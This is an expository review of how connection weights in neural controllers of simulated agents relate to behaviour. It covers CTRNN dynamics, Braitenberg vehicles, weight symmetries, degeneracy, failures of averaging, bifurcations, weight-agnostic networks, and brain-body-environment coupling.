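# Interpreting Neural-Network Controllers in Simulated Agents: From Connection Weights to Behaviour

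## Neural controllers, connection weights and behaviour

A neural controller is an artificial neural network that turns an agent's sensor readings into actions. Researchers in artificial life, evolutionary robotics and reinforcement learning give such controllers to simulated animals, robots and vehicles, and observe behaviours such as foraging, fleeing and flocking. Each controller is a list of numbers, most of them connection weights, which set how strongly, and with what sign, one neuron drives another. In a simulation, anyone can read the whole list but cannot tell from it alone why an agent forages. For more than thirty years, researchers have been looking for ways to explain behaviour from these numbers.

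### The agent and its network

Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, use the word "animat" for any such artificial creature, whether a physical robot or a simulated agent. An animat has sensors, a controller, motors, a body and a world to move in. Beer describes a very simple example in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*. Its body is a disc 30 units wide that slides left and right while objects fall from above. Seven rays fan out from the disc over an angle of 30 degrees and serve as an eye. When a ray meets an object, it feeds a sensory neuron a number that grows as the object comes nearer. Two motors push in opposite directions, and the difference between them sets the agent's speed. The agent's task is to catch circles and avoid diamonds.

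Each time the disc moves, the falling object shifts across the rays, which changes the next set of readings. This cycle, in which an agent's actions change what it senses next, is called a closed loop. In simulated ecologies such as PolyWorld, the loop also includes other agents, each with its own controller.

A neuron in one of these controllers multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and its own bias, which is a constant, and passes the total through a function that squeezes it into a fixed range. A positive weight makes the receiving neuron more active when the sending neuron is active, a negative weight makes it less active, and a weight of zero has the same effect as no connection.

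In a feedforward network the signals run one way only, from sensors to motors. Giardini, Hardy and daCunha (2026), in *Evolved Collectives Combine Complex Internal Representations with Simple Outputs*, steer the members of a simulated swarm with a small network of this kind. Each agent moves at constant speed, and its controller sets only how far it turns:

h = tanh(Wv + b)

Y = tanh(u · h + c)

Here v is the list of inputs, which gives the agent's position relative to each of its nearest neighbours. W is the table of weights from those inputs to eight "hidden" neurons, so called because they have no direct contact with sensors or motors, and b holds the hidden neurons' biases. The hidden neurons' outputs, h, pass through eight more weights, u, to a single output neuron with bias c. The function tanh keeps every output between −1 and 1. The final output, Y, is the turn. Its extremes correspond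 to a half-turn to one side or the other, before the simulation adds noise and caps the turning speed. An agent that attends to six neighbours has 12 inputs (two coordinates each), so its controller has 96 + 8 + 8 + 1 = 113 numbers. Together they implement the agent's policy, which is the rule that maps sensor readings to actions.

This network has no memory. The same readings always give the same Y, whatever happened a moment earlier. For agents that need a memory, many researchers use a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN, whose neurons change gradually and can feed back on one another. Its equation is

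τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(sⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

The state of neuron i is sᵢ, and dsᵢ/dt is its rate of change. The time constant τᵢ sets how quickly the neuron responds, with larger values making it slower. The weight wⱼᵢ is for the connection from neuron j to neuron i, though some papers reverse the subscripts. The bias of neuron j is θⱼ, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into an output between 0 and 1. Iᵢ is input from outside the network, such as a sensor reading. The sum is over all neurons that connect to i, which may include i itself.

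The term −sᵢ pulls the neuron's state towards zero, the terms to its right push it elsewhere, and the state moves towards the value where they balance. Suppose the weighted signals and the input add up to a steady 2 and the time constant is 10. Starting from 0, the state climbs at 0.2 per unit of time, then more and more slowly as it nears 2. If the input stops, the state takes time to fall, and loops among the neurons can keep it up for much longer. A CTRNN agent may therefore respond differently to the same sensor reading at different times.

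Neurobiologists use the same equation as a simplified model of real nerve cells, in which the output usually represents a cell's mean firing rate. Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, also notes that CTRNNs are universal approximators of dynamics, meaning that with enough neurons and suitable parameters they can approximate any dynamical system. This generality is useful for building agents but makes them harder to interpret, because knowing that an agent runs on a CTRNN rules out almost nothing about what it will do. The features particular to its controller are determined by the weights, biases and time constants.

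### Where the weights come from

Hardly anyone sets connection weights by hand. Cliff and his co-authors argued that hand design would become prohibitively difficult as robots grew more sophisticated, because the designer has to foresee how all the controller's parts may interact, both inside the network and through the robot's environment. They proposed evolving controllers instead, an approach now called neuroevolution.

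Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, describe the usual procedure for evolving controllers. The program starts with a population of random strings of symbols, each of which encodes a controller. It lets each controller run an agent for a while and gives it a fitness score based on how well the agent did. It then picks pairs of parents, favouring the fitter ones, splices their strings together, changes a few symbols at random and puts the offspring into the next generation. The cycle repeats until a stopping rule is met. In Giardini and colleagues' swarm, the fitness score is an agent's closeness to its neighbours, averaged over time, and the controllers settle after about 150,000 simulation steps.

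Reinforcement learning usually works on one network at a time. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that should make well-rewarded actions more likely. After a long training run, each weight is the result of a very large number of these shifts.

In both procedures, a weight matters only through its effect on a score for the agent's behaviour. Husbands and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the experimenter need not assume anything about how the agent will succeed. It also means that no weight comes with a stated purpose. Beer's disc scored higher the closer it ended up to a circle and the farther from a diamond, but the formula did not specify how to tell the two apart. Cliff and colleagues evolved controllers that steered simulated robots by sight, although the scores did not explicitly require the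 robots to use vision or specify what the weights from the visual sensors should do.

*Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) includes charts of the weights of one average-performing animat, in which eight groups of input connections stand out for their large weights. Other animats have similar charts, except for the worst performers, whose charts are nearly flat. The groups that stand out differ from one animat to the next, so the pattern found in one does not carry over to another. A large weight is some evidence that the network has come to depend on an input, but it does not show what the network uses the input for.

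### Braitenberg's vehicle

Some controllers are small enough to understand at a glance. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of them as thought experiments in his book *Vehicles* (1984). His Vehicle 2 has two sensors at the front and two motors, one on each side. Each sensor drives one motor at a speed proportional to the sensor's reading. *From Bricks to Brains* (Dawson et al., 2010) gives instructions for building Vehicle 2 in LEGO.

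When a light is ahead of the vehicle and to its left, the left sensor might read 0.8 and the right sensor 0.2. If both connections have a weight of 1 and are uncrossed, the left motor runs at 0.8 and the right motor at 0.2, so the vehicle turns right, away from the light. If the connections cross, the left motor runs at 0.2 and the right motor at 0.8, so the vehicle turns left, towards the light. Braitenberg's Vehicle 3 has negative weights, so light slows its motors. For comparison, Vehicle 3's motors can have a resting speed of 1 and its connections weights of −1.

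| Wiring | Left motor | Right motor | First turn | Speed close to the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrossed, weights +1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Away | High |
| Crossed, weights +1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Towards | High |
| Uncrossed, weights −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Towards | Low |
| Crossed, weights −1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Away | Low |

Lecture notes from the University of Sussex quote Braitenberg describing these four machines as characters: the first is a coward, the second is aggressive, the third "loves" the source and the fourth is an explorer. He meant this playfully, as his readers know that the machine contains two wires. Words such as "forage" and "flee" also describe what an observer sees, and no entry in the list of weights is labelled with them.

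Braitenberg concluded from these machines that it is easier to invent one than to work out from its behaviour how it operates, a rule he called the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007) includes the passage and has students test it on onlookers. Braitenberg argues in the passage that many different mechanisms produce identical behaviour, so an observer who may not look inside a machine can never be certain which mechanism it contains, and tends to guess at something too complicated. This argument is much weaker for simulated agents, whose mechanisms can be inspected. But his other argument still applies, that an inventor reasons along a straight path from parts to behaviour, whereas an analyst has to search for the path. Even for the four machines in the table, more than 25 years passed before Rañó's *A Model and Formal Analysis of Braitenberg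 Vehicles 2 and 3* presented the first joint mathematical treatment, as a nonlinear dynamical system.

Evolved controllers are arguably harder to explain than the rule suggests. According to Dawson et al., building leads to simpler explanations because the builder already knows the components. When evolution does the building, nobody has that knowledge. Technion's *Neurally Driven Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, a project on two-wheeled light-seeking vehicles, tried to recover some of it from the evolutionary record. The project used NEAT, an algorithm that evolves a network's wiring along with its weights and records when each new part arose, though the team still had to work out what the parts did. The team compared networks from just before and just after a jump in fitness, and treated older parts as probably more important. This allowed them to cut one controller down to its essential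 connections and then explain the vehicle's route to a target by way of a refuelling light.

### Levels of behaviour and aims of a mapping

"Behaviour" can mean a single action, one agent's path through time, or a pattern in a whole population, and a method may work for one of these and fail for the others. Two agents can take the same action at one instant and still follow different paths. In the table, the crossed vehicle with positive weights and the uncrossed vehicle with negative weights have the same motor speeds, 0.2 and 0.8. Once both have turned to face the light at close range, each sensor reads 0.9, and the first vehicle runs both motors at 0.9 while the second runs both at 0.1.

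A single action can be calculated from the weights, the current sensor readings and, in a CTRNN, the current states of the neurons. An agent's path also depends on its body and the world. Beer therefore treats behaviour as a trajectory of the coupled system of nervous system, body and environment, rather than attributing it to any one of them.

In a population, an agent's behaviour also depends on the other agents. Dawson et al. describe a student who built two Vehicle 2 robots and mounted a lamp on the back of one so that the other would follow it. It never did, even after she made brighter lamps. Onlookers saw the robots interact in complicated ways that the lamps clearly affected but that she had not planned, even though she knew both controllers completely. The gap between knowing the controllers and understanding the behaviour is wider in larger groups. The swarms of Giardini and colleagues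 form long streams, stationary round clusters and many other patterns, although each agent's controller outputs only a turn. Giardini and colleagues describe the link between the inside of the controller and the order of the group as still unclear.

Researchers may want a mapping between weights and behaviour for prediction, explanation or control. Prediction means working out from the weights what the agent will do. Explanation means identifying which parts of the controller produce the behaviour and by what steps. Control means knowing which weights to alter to get a chosen change.

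Explanation and prediction do not always come together, although Beer reports that his analysis yielded both explanatory insight and testable predictions. Anyone can predict a simulated agent perfectly by rerunning the simulation with the same weights and random numbers, but this explains nothing. Conversely, in Braitenberg's Vehicle 4, a motor speeds up with the stimulus only to a certain point and then slows down. Every part of the vehicle is understood, yet according to the University of Sussex notes, one has to run it to find out what it will do.

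Control is also separable from explanation. When neuroevolution succeeds, it changes behaviour in a chosen direction without anyone needing to understand the resulting network. A full explanation also doesn't make every change possible. Someone who understands both weights of the aggressive vehicle still can't make it stop gently in front of the light using positive weights, because any positive weight makes the motors run faster as the light gets closer. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) reports a recent case of control, in which two language models wrote working steering controllers for a tractor into a network whose 253 weights all started at zero, using 53 and 50 non-zero weights. This is invention, the downhill direction in Braitenberg's terms, and it doesn't show whether the same models could explain 253 weights produced by evolution.

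## Why weights and behaviour do not correspond one to one

In Oksanen's tractor experiment, two language models filled the same network with different weights, and both versions steered the tractor. Working behaviour therefore does not determine the weights. Weights and behaviour fail to correspond one to one for four reasons. Different weight settings can compute exactly the same function (exact symmetry), and networks that compute different functions can still behave alike (degeneracy). A small change in one weight can produce a different kind of behaviour. A network's wiring can also produce a behaviour almost regardless of the values of its weights.

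### One function, many weight settings

The order of the hidden neurons in Giardini and colleagues' swarm controller is arbitrary. If someone swaps neuron 2 with neuron 5, moving each one's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight together, the output neuron adds up the same terms in a different order and the agent turns exactly as before. The function tanh allows a further change. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x),

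0.5 · tanh(2v − 1) = −0.5 · tanh(−2v + 1)

so reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight also leaves the output alone. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) surveys many such changes.

A layer of n tanh neurons has n! possible orders and 2ⁿ possible patterns of signs, so three neurons give 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent weight settings. The eight in the swarm controller give 10,321,920, and 64 neurons give about 2.3 × 10¹⁰⁸. *Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution* (2011) explains that these equivalent settings arise in every hidden layer, so the counts multiply in a deeper network. Reordering neurons also gives equivalent settings in a CTRNN. Flipping signs does too if some of the biases change to compensate, because the logistic function satisfies σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x).

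For a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, none of them redundant, these copies are the only ones. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) proves this even for networks that are known to agree only on a limited region of inputs. This matters for agents because their sensors report only a limited range of values.

A network with redundant neurons has infinitely many versions that have different weights but behave identically. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) lists duplicate neurons as one kind of redundancy. If two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same effect as 3 and −2. A chart of the second version would show a large weight of 3 that means very little. In networks of rectified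 linear neurons, the size of a weight is arbitrary even without redundancy. These neurons output zero for a negative total and the total itself otherwise, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the network's output.

Symmetry causes problems when someone combines two networks. A single tanh neuron with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 1 computes the same function as one with weights −2 and −1, but averaging the two makes both weights zero, so the output is always zero. In neuroevolution, this is called the "competing conventions" problem. Two good parents may have useless offspring because they encode the same solution with different weights.

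Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, measured how much accuracy image classifiers lose when their weights are averaged. They trained 400 networks on each of two image collections and formed 200 pairs. On the harder collection, CIFAR-10, the parents classified about 40% of images correctly, while the plain average of a pair got 10%, no better than guessing. They then recorded how every neuron responded to the same batch of images, matched the two parents' neurons by how well their responses correlated, and reordered them before averaging again. This raised accuracy to 25%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, matching removed nearly all the loss.

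Imperfect matching may explain part of the remaining loss on CIFAR-10. Uriot and Izzo also point out that one network may have learned something its partner has not, in which case some neurons have no counterpart to match.

### Different networks, same behaviour

The best-known demonstration of degeneracy comes from the lobster. Its stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells, produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled the circuit with one neuron of each type and seven synapses, the biological counterparts of weighted connections. They prepared five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from zero to 100 nanosiemens, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

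The neurons fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of the model circuits, or 20%. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues used recordings from 99 lobsters to measure 15 features of the real rhythm, such as the length of each burst. They kept only the model circuits that came within two standard deviations of the lobster average on all 15. This left 452,516 circuits, 2.2% of the total. Two of these produced almost indistinguishable rhythms, although every conductance the paper plots for them differed by a factor of three or more.

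Six of the seven synapses took every tested strength somewhere among the successful circuits, but the seventh, from the second neuron in the firing order to the third, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of them. The choice of pacemaker neuron largely determined the speed of the rhythm. The database also contains the reverse of degeneracy. Five circuits with identical synapses but different neurons gave five very different outputs, and only one of them resembled the pyloric rhythm. In a CTRNN, changing the biases or time constants can likewise change the behaviour while the weights stay the same.

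Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, doubted that a database of models could show how real nervous systems are built, but considered the question unsettled. Their doubt matters less for simulated agents, whose controllers are themselves models. A caveat from Prinz and colleagues is more relevant. Their circuits had to produce only one rhythm, and they noted that requiring good performance under varied chemical conditions might exclude many of the successful circuits. Requiring one network to make an agent forage, flee and flock may similarly limit which networks work.

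Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested whether harder tasks leave less room for variety. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, such as storing bits and tracking a position from velocity signals, with 50 different random starts for each condition. To compare two tables of recurrent weights, W₁ and W₂, they used the distance

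d = min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖

where P runs through all reorderings of the neurons. They also compared the networks' dynamics, meaning how the activity unfolds over time, and their behaviour, measured by how much the networks' errors varied on trials longer than those used in training.

As the tasks became harder, the networks' dynamics became more alike and their errors varied less, but their weights moved further apart. Larger networks were more alike on all three measures. Some of the measured distance between weights may be due to symmetry, because d corrects for the order of the neurons but not for sign flips, which can leave the behaviour of a tanh network unchanged. Still, the opposite trends give a good reason to compare agents by their dynamics when their weights look unrelated.

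*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reduces each network's dynamics to a graph. Networks trained with identical settings had found qualitatively different solutions, but the graphs sorted them into a handful of classes, much as researchers have sorted evolved walking controllers by their dynamics. Training pressures influence which solution appears. According to *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026), pressure to keep weights small leads to a minimal solution, in which the input, recurrent and output weights line up along one direction. Pressure to keep activity low instead spreads the same memory over many patterns of activity. Someone who has analysed only one trained network can't tell which of its features are general, so *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural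 networks* (2026) treats repeated training runs as essential.

### Why an average controller may not work

Averaging the weights of a population of agents can give a misleading summary of them, even without any reordering. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) showed how averaging can fail in a model of a single nerve cell. The model had five adjustable conductances, each of which sets how strongly one type of current can flow through the cell's membrane. Out of 2,000 random settings, 164 gave a cell that fired one spike per burst, but a cell built from the average of each conductance over those 164 fired three. They also sampled 500 settings within one standard deviation of the average, taking account of how the conductances varied together, and only 28% of these fired a single spike.

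Averaging failed for the single-spike cells because of their sodium and potassium conductances. A second spike needs enough potassium current to reset the cell and enough sodium current to start the spike, so a shortage of either limits the cell to a single spike. One single-spike cell had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20, and another had 50 and 100. Halfway between them, at 225 and 60, both currents are sufficient for a second spike. On a plot of sodium against potassium conductance, the single-spike cells form an L, and their average falls outside it. Averaging worked for cells that fire two or more spikes because their conductances do not form such a shape.

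Averaging also works for Braitenberg's vehicles, because their motor speeds are linear in their weights. Averaging the two vehicles that turn towards the light gives a vehicle with a resting speed of 0.5, weights of +0.5 on its two crossed connections and weights of −0.5 on its two uncrossed ones. With sensor readings of 0.8 and 0.2, its motors run at 0.2 and 0.8, the same speeds as in both originals. When it faces the light at close range, both motors run at 0.5, halfway between the originals' speeds of 0.9 and 0.1. With hidden neurons, averaging the weights is no longer guaranteed to average the motor speeds, because the neurons' outputs are not linear in their weights.

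Averaging weights across simulated agents requires that the neurons correspond and that the average is itself a working controller. Correspondence is plausible within a family of agents that inherited the same layout from a recent common ancestor, but very doubtful between separate evolutionary runs. To check the average, Golowasch and colleagues recommend plotting parameters against each other, because separate histograms of their sodium and potassium values did not show the L shape. In a simulation, it is even simpler to run an agent with the averaged weights.

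Researchers have averaged some larger networks, independently trained image classifiers, with little loss in performance after reordering their neurons. But *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that most of the evidence is for a weak form of this result, in which each pair of networks gets its own reordering. Averaging a whole population requires one arrangement of neurons that works for every member. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, cite earlier reports that the networks also have to be wide enough, in one case 32 times the standard width. A controller with eight hidden neurons is very narrow by comparison.

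### When a small change matters

A single CTRNN neuron connected to itself is enough to show how abruptly a weight can matter. Let its self-weight be w, its bias −w/2 and its outside input zero. Its equation is then

τ ds/dt = −s + w σ(s − w/2)

The state s = w/2 is always a resting state, because σ(0) = 1/2 and the two terms cancel. Writing x = s − w/2 for the distance from that state gives

τ dx/dt = −x + w(σ(x) − 1/2)

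The term −x pulls the neuron back to x = 0, and the other term pushes it away. Near zero the curve σ is almost a straight line, with slope σ(0)(1 − σ(0)) = 1/4, which is the steepest slope it has anywhere. For small x, therefore,

τ dx/dt ≈ (w/4 − 1)x

The sign of the bracket changes at w = 4. Below 4, the pull is stronger than the push near zero, and because the slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, the pull is stronger at every other distance too. The neuron therefore has one resting state, at zero, and returns to it from any starting value. Above 4, the push is stronger near zero, so x moves away from zero. Because the size of w(σ(x) − 1/2) always stays below w/2, x can't grow forever, and the neuron settles at a balance point on one side of zero or the other.

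At w = 3, a small disturbance fades to about 37% of its size in 4τ, and the neuron's output settles at 0.5 whatever input it received earlier. At w = 6, the balance points are x ≈ ±2.58, where the outputs are about 0.07 and 0.93. A brief positive input that carries x above zero leaves the output at 0.93 long after the input ends, and a brief negative input can return it to 0.07, so the neuron can store one bit. An agent with this neuron could keep turning towards food it can no longer see, while an otherwise identical agent with w = 3 could do so only briefly.

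This is a bifurcation, a qualitative change in a system's dynamics when a parameter crosses a critical value. Moving w from 3.9 to 4.1 replaces one stable state with two, although their outputs are still close together, at about 0.37 and 0.63. Doubling w from 6 to 12 keeps both states and only moves their outputs closer to 0 and 1. The distance between two weight settings is thus a poor measure of how differently the agents will behave.

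The self-weight alone doesn't determine how many stable states a neuron has either. At w = 6, the neuron has two only if its bias lies between about −3.42 and −2.58. With a bias of 0, it has one, with an output above 0.99. A steady input has the same effect as a shift in the bias, so a sensor that stays active can erase the neuron's memory without any change to the weights. Beer's 2021 paper maps where such boundaries lie in larger CTRNNs, including the points that one can reach only by tuning two parameters at once.

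### Behaviour carried by the wiring

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, asked how much a network could do if the values of its weights hardly mattered. Their search starts with very sparse networks with no hidden neurons. It tests each network on the agent's task with six weight values (−2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2), giving every connection the same value in each test. It then ranks the networks, usually by average score and number of connections, but a fifth of the time by average and best score. It makes variants of the better networks by adding a neuron, adding a connection or changing an activation function, the function that turns a neuron's total input into its output. The choices include tanh, a sine wave, a step and a bell curve. The search never adjusts individual weights.

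The agents had three tasks: swinging a hanging pole upright by moving a cart and then balancing it, walking on two legs over rough ground, and driving a car round a track seen from above. Gaier and Ha compared the best networks from the search with conventional networks with fixed wiring. The table gives mean rewards over 100 trials, which are comparable only between the two rows for the same task.

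| Task and network | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Individually tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, weight-agnostic | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Pole, conventional | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walker, weight-agnostic | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walker, conventional | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Car, weight-agnostic | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Car, conventional | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

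With a well-chosen shared weight, the pole balanced after a few swings, the walker moved inefficiently but effectively, and the car cut corners. Much of the pole controller's behaviour can be understood from its wiring diagram. Connections from the cart's position push the cart back towards the middle of the track. A neuron with a bell-curve activation function receives the pole's angular speed, so it is most active when the pole is still, and it then pushes the cart. These opposing pushes swing the pole up, and they remain opposed over a wide range of shared weights.

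The weights still matter, though. Performance collapsed when each connection got its own random weight, and Gaier and Ha concluded that consistency, especially in sign, is important even where size is not. A single random weight shared by all connections was also unreliable for the walker, which had a mean score of 51 and a standard deviation of 108. Tuning the weights individually improved every score, and the conventional networks then did about as well as those found by the search. The searched networks were robust to changes in the shared weight only because the search selected for it. When Gaier and Ha searched with the weight fixed at 0.7, they found better networks sooner, but these failed completely at 0.6.

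Wiring can be described as weights, since a missing connection is the same as a weight of zero. The pole controller then becomes a table of zeros and one repeated number, and its behaviour depends on which entries are zero. But the table omits the activation functions. Gaier and Ha suspect that the variety of these functions is essential, though they did little to test this.

### What remains possible

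All four facts leave one direction of the mapping intact: a complete description of a controller still fixes its policy.

Symmetry rules out comparing two controllers weight by weight in the order a program stores them. Researchers can still match the neurons first, or use methods that ignore neuron order, such as the weight-reading networks described in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Because of degeneracy, researchers cannot infer a controller from behaviour alone or assume that one agent's mechanism is also another's. Each controller may still be fully explainable, and a large sample can reveal what all the working ones have in common, as with the weak synapse in the lobster circuits.

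Thresholds such as w = 4 make it unsafe to predict an agent's behaviour from that of another agent with similar weights, unless one knows that no threshold lies between them. In small networks, one can often calculate the thresholds. Weight-agnostic networks show that the weights cannot be interpreted without the wiring diagram. For small controllers, one can instead start with the diagram and then examine the weights.

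## How much of an agent's behaviour lies in its weights

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its controller's policy, because the sensor readings it gets depend on its body, its surroundings and its own earlier actions. Many researchers in evolutionary robotics conclude that weights alone cannot explain behaviour. They argue that behaviour is a path of the coupled system of controller, body and world, and that the same weights give a different path in another body or world. If both premises hold, behaviour is not a property of the weights alone.

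### Behaviour as a path of the whole system

Beer accepts the first premise in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*. An extreme case in its favour is a simulated machine that McGeer built in 1990, which Nolfi describes in *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System*. The machine has two legs and walks down a four-degree slope with no motors and no controller, so there are no weights to read. Gravity and the impact of the feet move the legs, and McGeer chose the leg length, leg mass and foot size to make the gait steady.

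Most agents do have a controller, and Nolfi ran an experiment with one. He evolved a small wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors to find a cylinder in a walled arena and stay close to it. In every repetition, the evolved robots managed this with four simple responses. They turned left when the right sensors were active, turned right when the left sensors were active, backed away from anything in front, and otherwise drove forward. These responses were enough even though the task seems to require telling cylinders from walls, which is hard because the sensor readings near the two largely overlap. The same left turn has different effects near each object. Close to a cylinder, it changes the robot's position so that the next reading triggers a right turn, and the robot keeps swinging back and forth beside the cylinder. Close to a wall, it leads to a reading that triggers another left turn,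 until the robot faces open space and drives off.

Nolfi calls such behaviour emergent, and claims that an observer can hardly predict it even with complete knowledge of the controller, the body, the environment and the rules of their interaction. He reasons that small differences in sensor readings can lead to very different actions, and that small differences in action add up over time. His explanation of the robot weakens the claim a little, since it relies only on the four responses and the shapes of the objects. But he gave it after watching the robots, and he warns that the four responses are a rough summary. Whether the robot stays by the cylinder at all depends on how sharply it turns for a given reading, which in turn depends on the exact numbers.

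### The same network in two worlds

In *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, Candadai and Izquierdo (2018) tested directly whether one set of weights can produce two behaviours. They used the disc with seven rays from Beer's experiments and gave it two tasks: catching falling circles while avoiding falling lines, and balancing a pole attached to its centre. Their best agent with two interneurons (neurons between the sensors and the motors) scored 95.8% on the first task and 95.4% on the second. Nothing in the network changed between tasks, and the agent received no signal indicating which task it was facing.

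For part of each task, the interneurons and motor neurons were active in almost exactly the same way, although the agent was keeping a circle on its outermost ray in one task and a pole near the middle of its view in the other. Someone who recorded only the neurons during this phase could not have told which task the agent was doing. The difference arose earlier, when the agent brought the two objects to different rays. Candadai and Izquierdo also cite a 2008 experiment by Izquierdo and Buhrmann, in which one unchanged network controlled two different bodies, one for walking and one for following a chemical.

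The premise therefore holds, but it is easy to overstate. Candadai and Izquierdo's agent could do both tasks because they selected it for both. Agents evolved only to balance the pole sorted objects no better than random controllers, and agents evolved only to sort were barely better than random at balancing. A controller moved to a new environment is more likely to fail than to show a second skill. Some controllers, such as one that ignores its sensors, behave much the same in any environment.

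### Two agents with one neuron each

A stronger version of the argument is that coupling can give a controller's own neurons a kind of activity they could not have in isolation. Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, set out to build the smallest example they could. Their agents are discs on an empty, unlimited plane. Each has two motors and two sound sensors, and emits a constant sound from its centre. Sound fades with distance and fades further if it passes through the listener's body, so the two sensors get different readings. The agents cannot hear themselves, and they bounce when they collide.

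Froese and colleagues evolved CTRNNs with three neurons, rewarding pairs of identical agents for getting close together and staying there. Once the agents could find each other from any starting position, the researchers cut all the connections of the third neuron and evolved the damaged network for a few dozen generations, until it had more or less recovered. Then they did the same to the second neuron, which left one motor running at a constant speed. To their surprise, one neuron was enough for the agents to find each other. The agents spiral towards each other and collide, and the activity of their neurons then goes up and down without ever quite repeating itself.

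One such neuron cannot oscillate in isolation, whatever its weights. With no input, its rate of change depends only on its own state. To oscillate, the state would have to pass through the same value while rising and while falling. But each value has only one rate of change, which cannot be both positive and negative. The state can therefore only rise or only fall, and because it stays within bounds, it settles at a resting state, or fixed point. A neuron with a steady input also settles, but at a different state.

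The state of two neurons moves on a plane, where it can go round in a loop but cannot cross its own path, because the crossing point would need two directions of travel. The Poincaré-Bendixson theorem shows that this rules out chaos, meaning activity that never repeats and in which tiny differences grow until they dominate. In three dimensions, one stretch of a path can pass over another, and chaos becomes possible.

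The coupled pair has enough dimensions for it. Its state has five variables: the two neurons' states, the distance between the agents, and each agent's direction relative to the other's heading. Even a lone agent near a fixed loudspeaker would have three: its neuron's state, its distance from the speaker and the speaker's direction relative to its heading. The dimension argument therefore shows that the neuron needs a body and a sound source, but not that it needs a partner.

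To test for chaos, Froese and colleagues ran the pair for 3,000 time units, ten times as long as the trials used in evolution, and analysed the activity of one neuron. They estimated that a three-dimensional system produced this activity, and they calculated an estimate of its largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two nearly identical states move apart (if positive) or together (if negative). The exponent was 0.091 for the neuron in the coupled agent, so a small difference doubles about every 7.6 time units, and −0.414 for the isolated neuron. For comparison, they cite an exponent of 0.010 for a three-neuron CTRNN, the smallest isolated one in which Beer had observed chaos. A test for determinism gave 0.93, where 1 means fully deterministic, and they attributed the shortfall to the simulation's small time steps.

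The oscillation is better established than the chaos. It is plain from the recordings, and a proof shows that an isolated neuron cannot oscillate. The evidence for chaos is a small positive exponent, estimated from the activity of one evolved solution. The collisions are a further complication, because the theorem is about smooth motion and a bounce is a sudden jump. When Froese and colleagues let the agents pass through each other, the behaviour was unchanged until they would first have collided, after about 175 time units. The agents then came to rest exactly on top of each other, and both neurons settled. Froese and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search systematically for other solutions and cannot tell how typical this one is.

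Froese and colleagues answer the obvious objection, that any neuron will oscillate if someone feeds it an oscillating signal, by pointing out that nobody supplies one here. Each neuron's input depends on its own earlier output, through the motors, the bodies and the partner's response. They wanted this result for a philosophical dispute about whether a mind can extend beyond the brain. Critics of that idea hold that the things a mind interacts with need not be part of it. Whichever side is right, one cannot work out the neuron's activity from its weights without including the rest of the loop.

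### Partners that respond

Later experiments include some of the repetitions that earlier ones lacked. In *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics*, Candadai, Setzler and colleagues (2019) ran evolution 100 times on pairs of agents with two neurons each. They selected for neural entropy, which is high when the neurons' outputs spread evenly over many values. Interacting agents reached significantly higher entropy than agents evolved alone. With their sensors switched off, their entropy fell below that of agents evolved alone, so they had not simply evolved more complex networks.

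In *Shrunken Social Brains*, Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues (2021) found that activity had more dimensions in interacting agents with two neurons than in lone agents with three, although the entropies of the two groups did not differ significantly. The lone agents had no sensory input, so the comparison does not separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of having any input.

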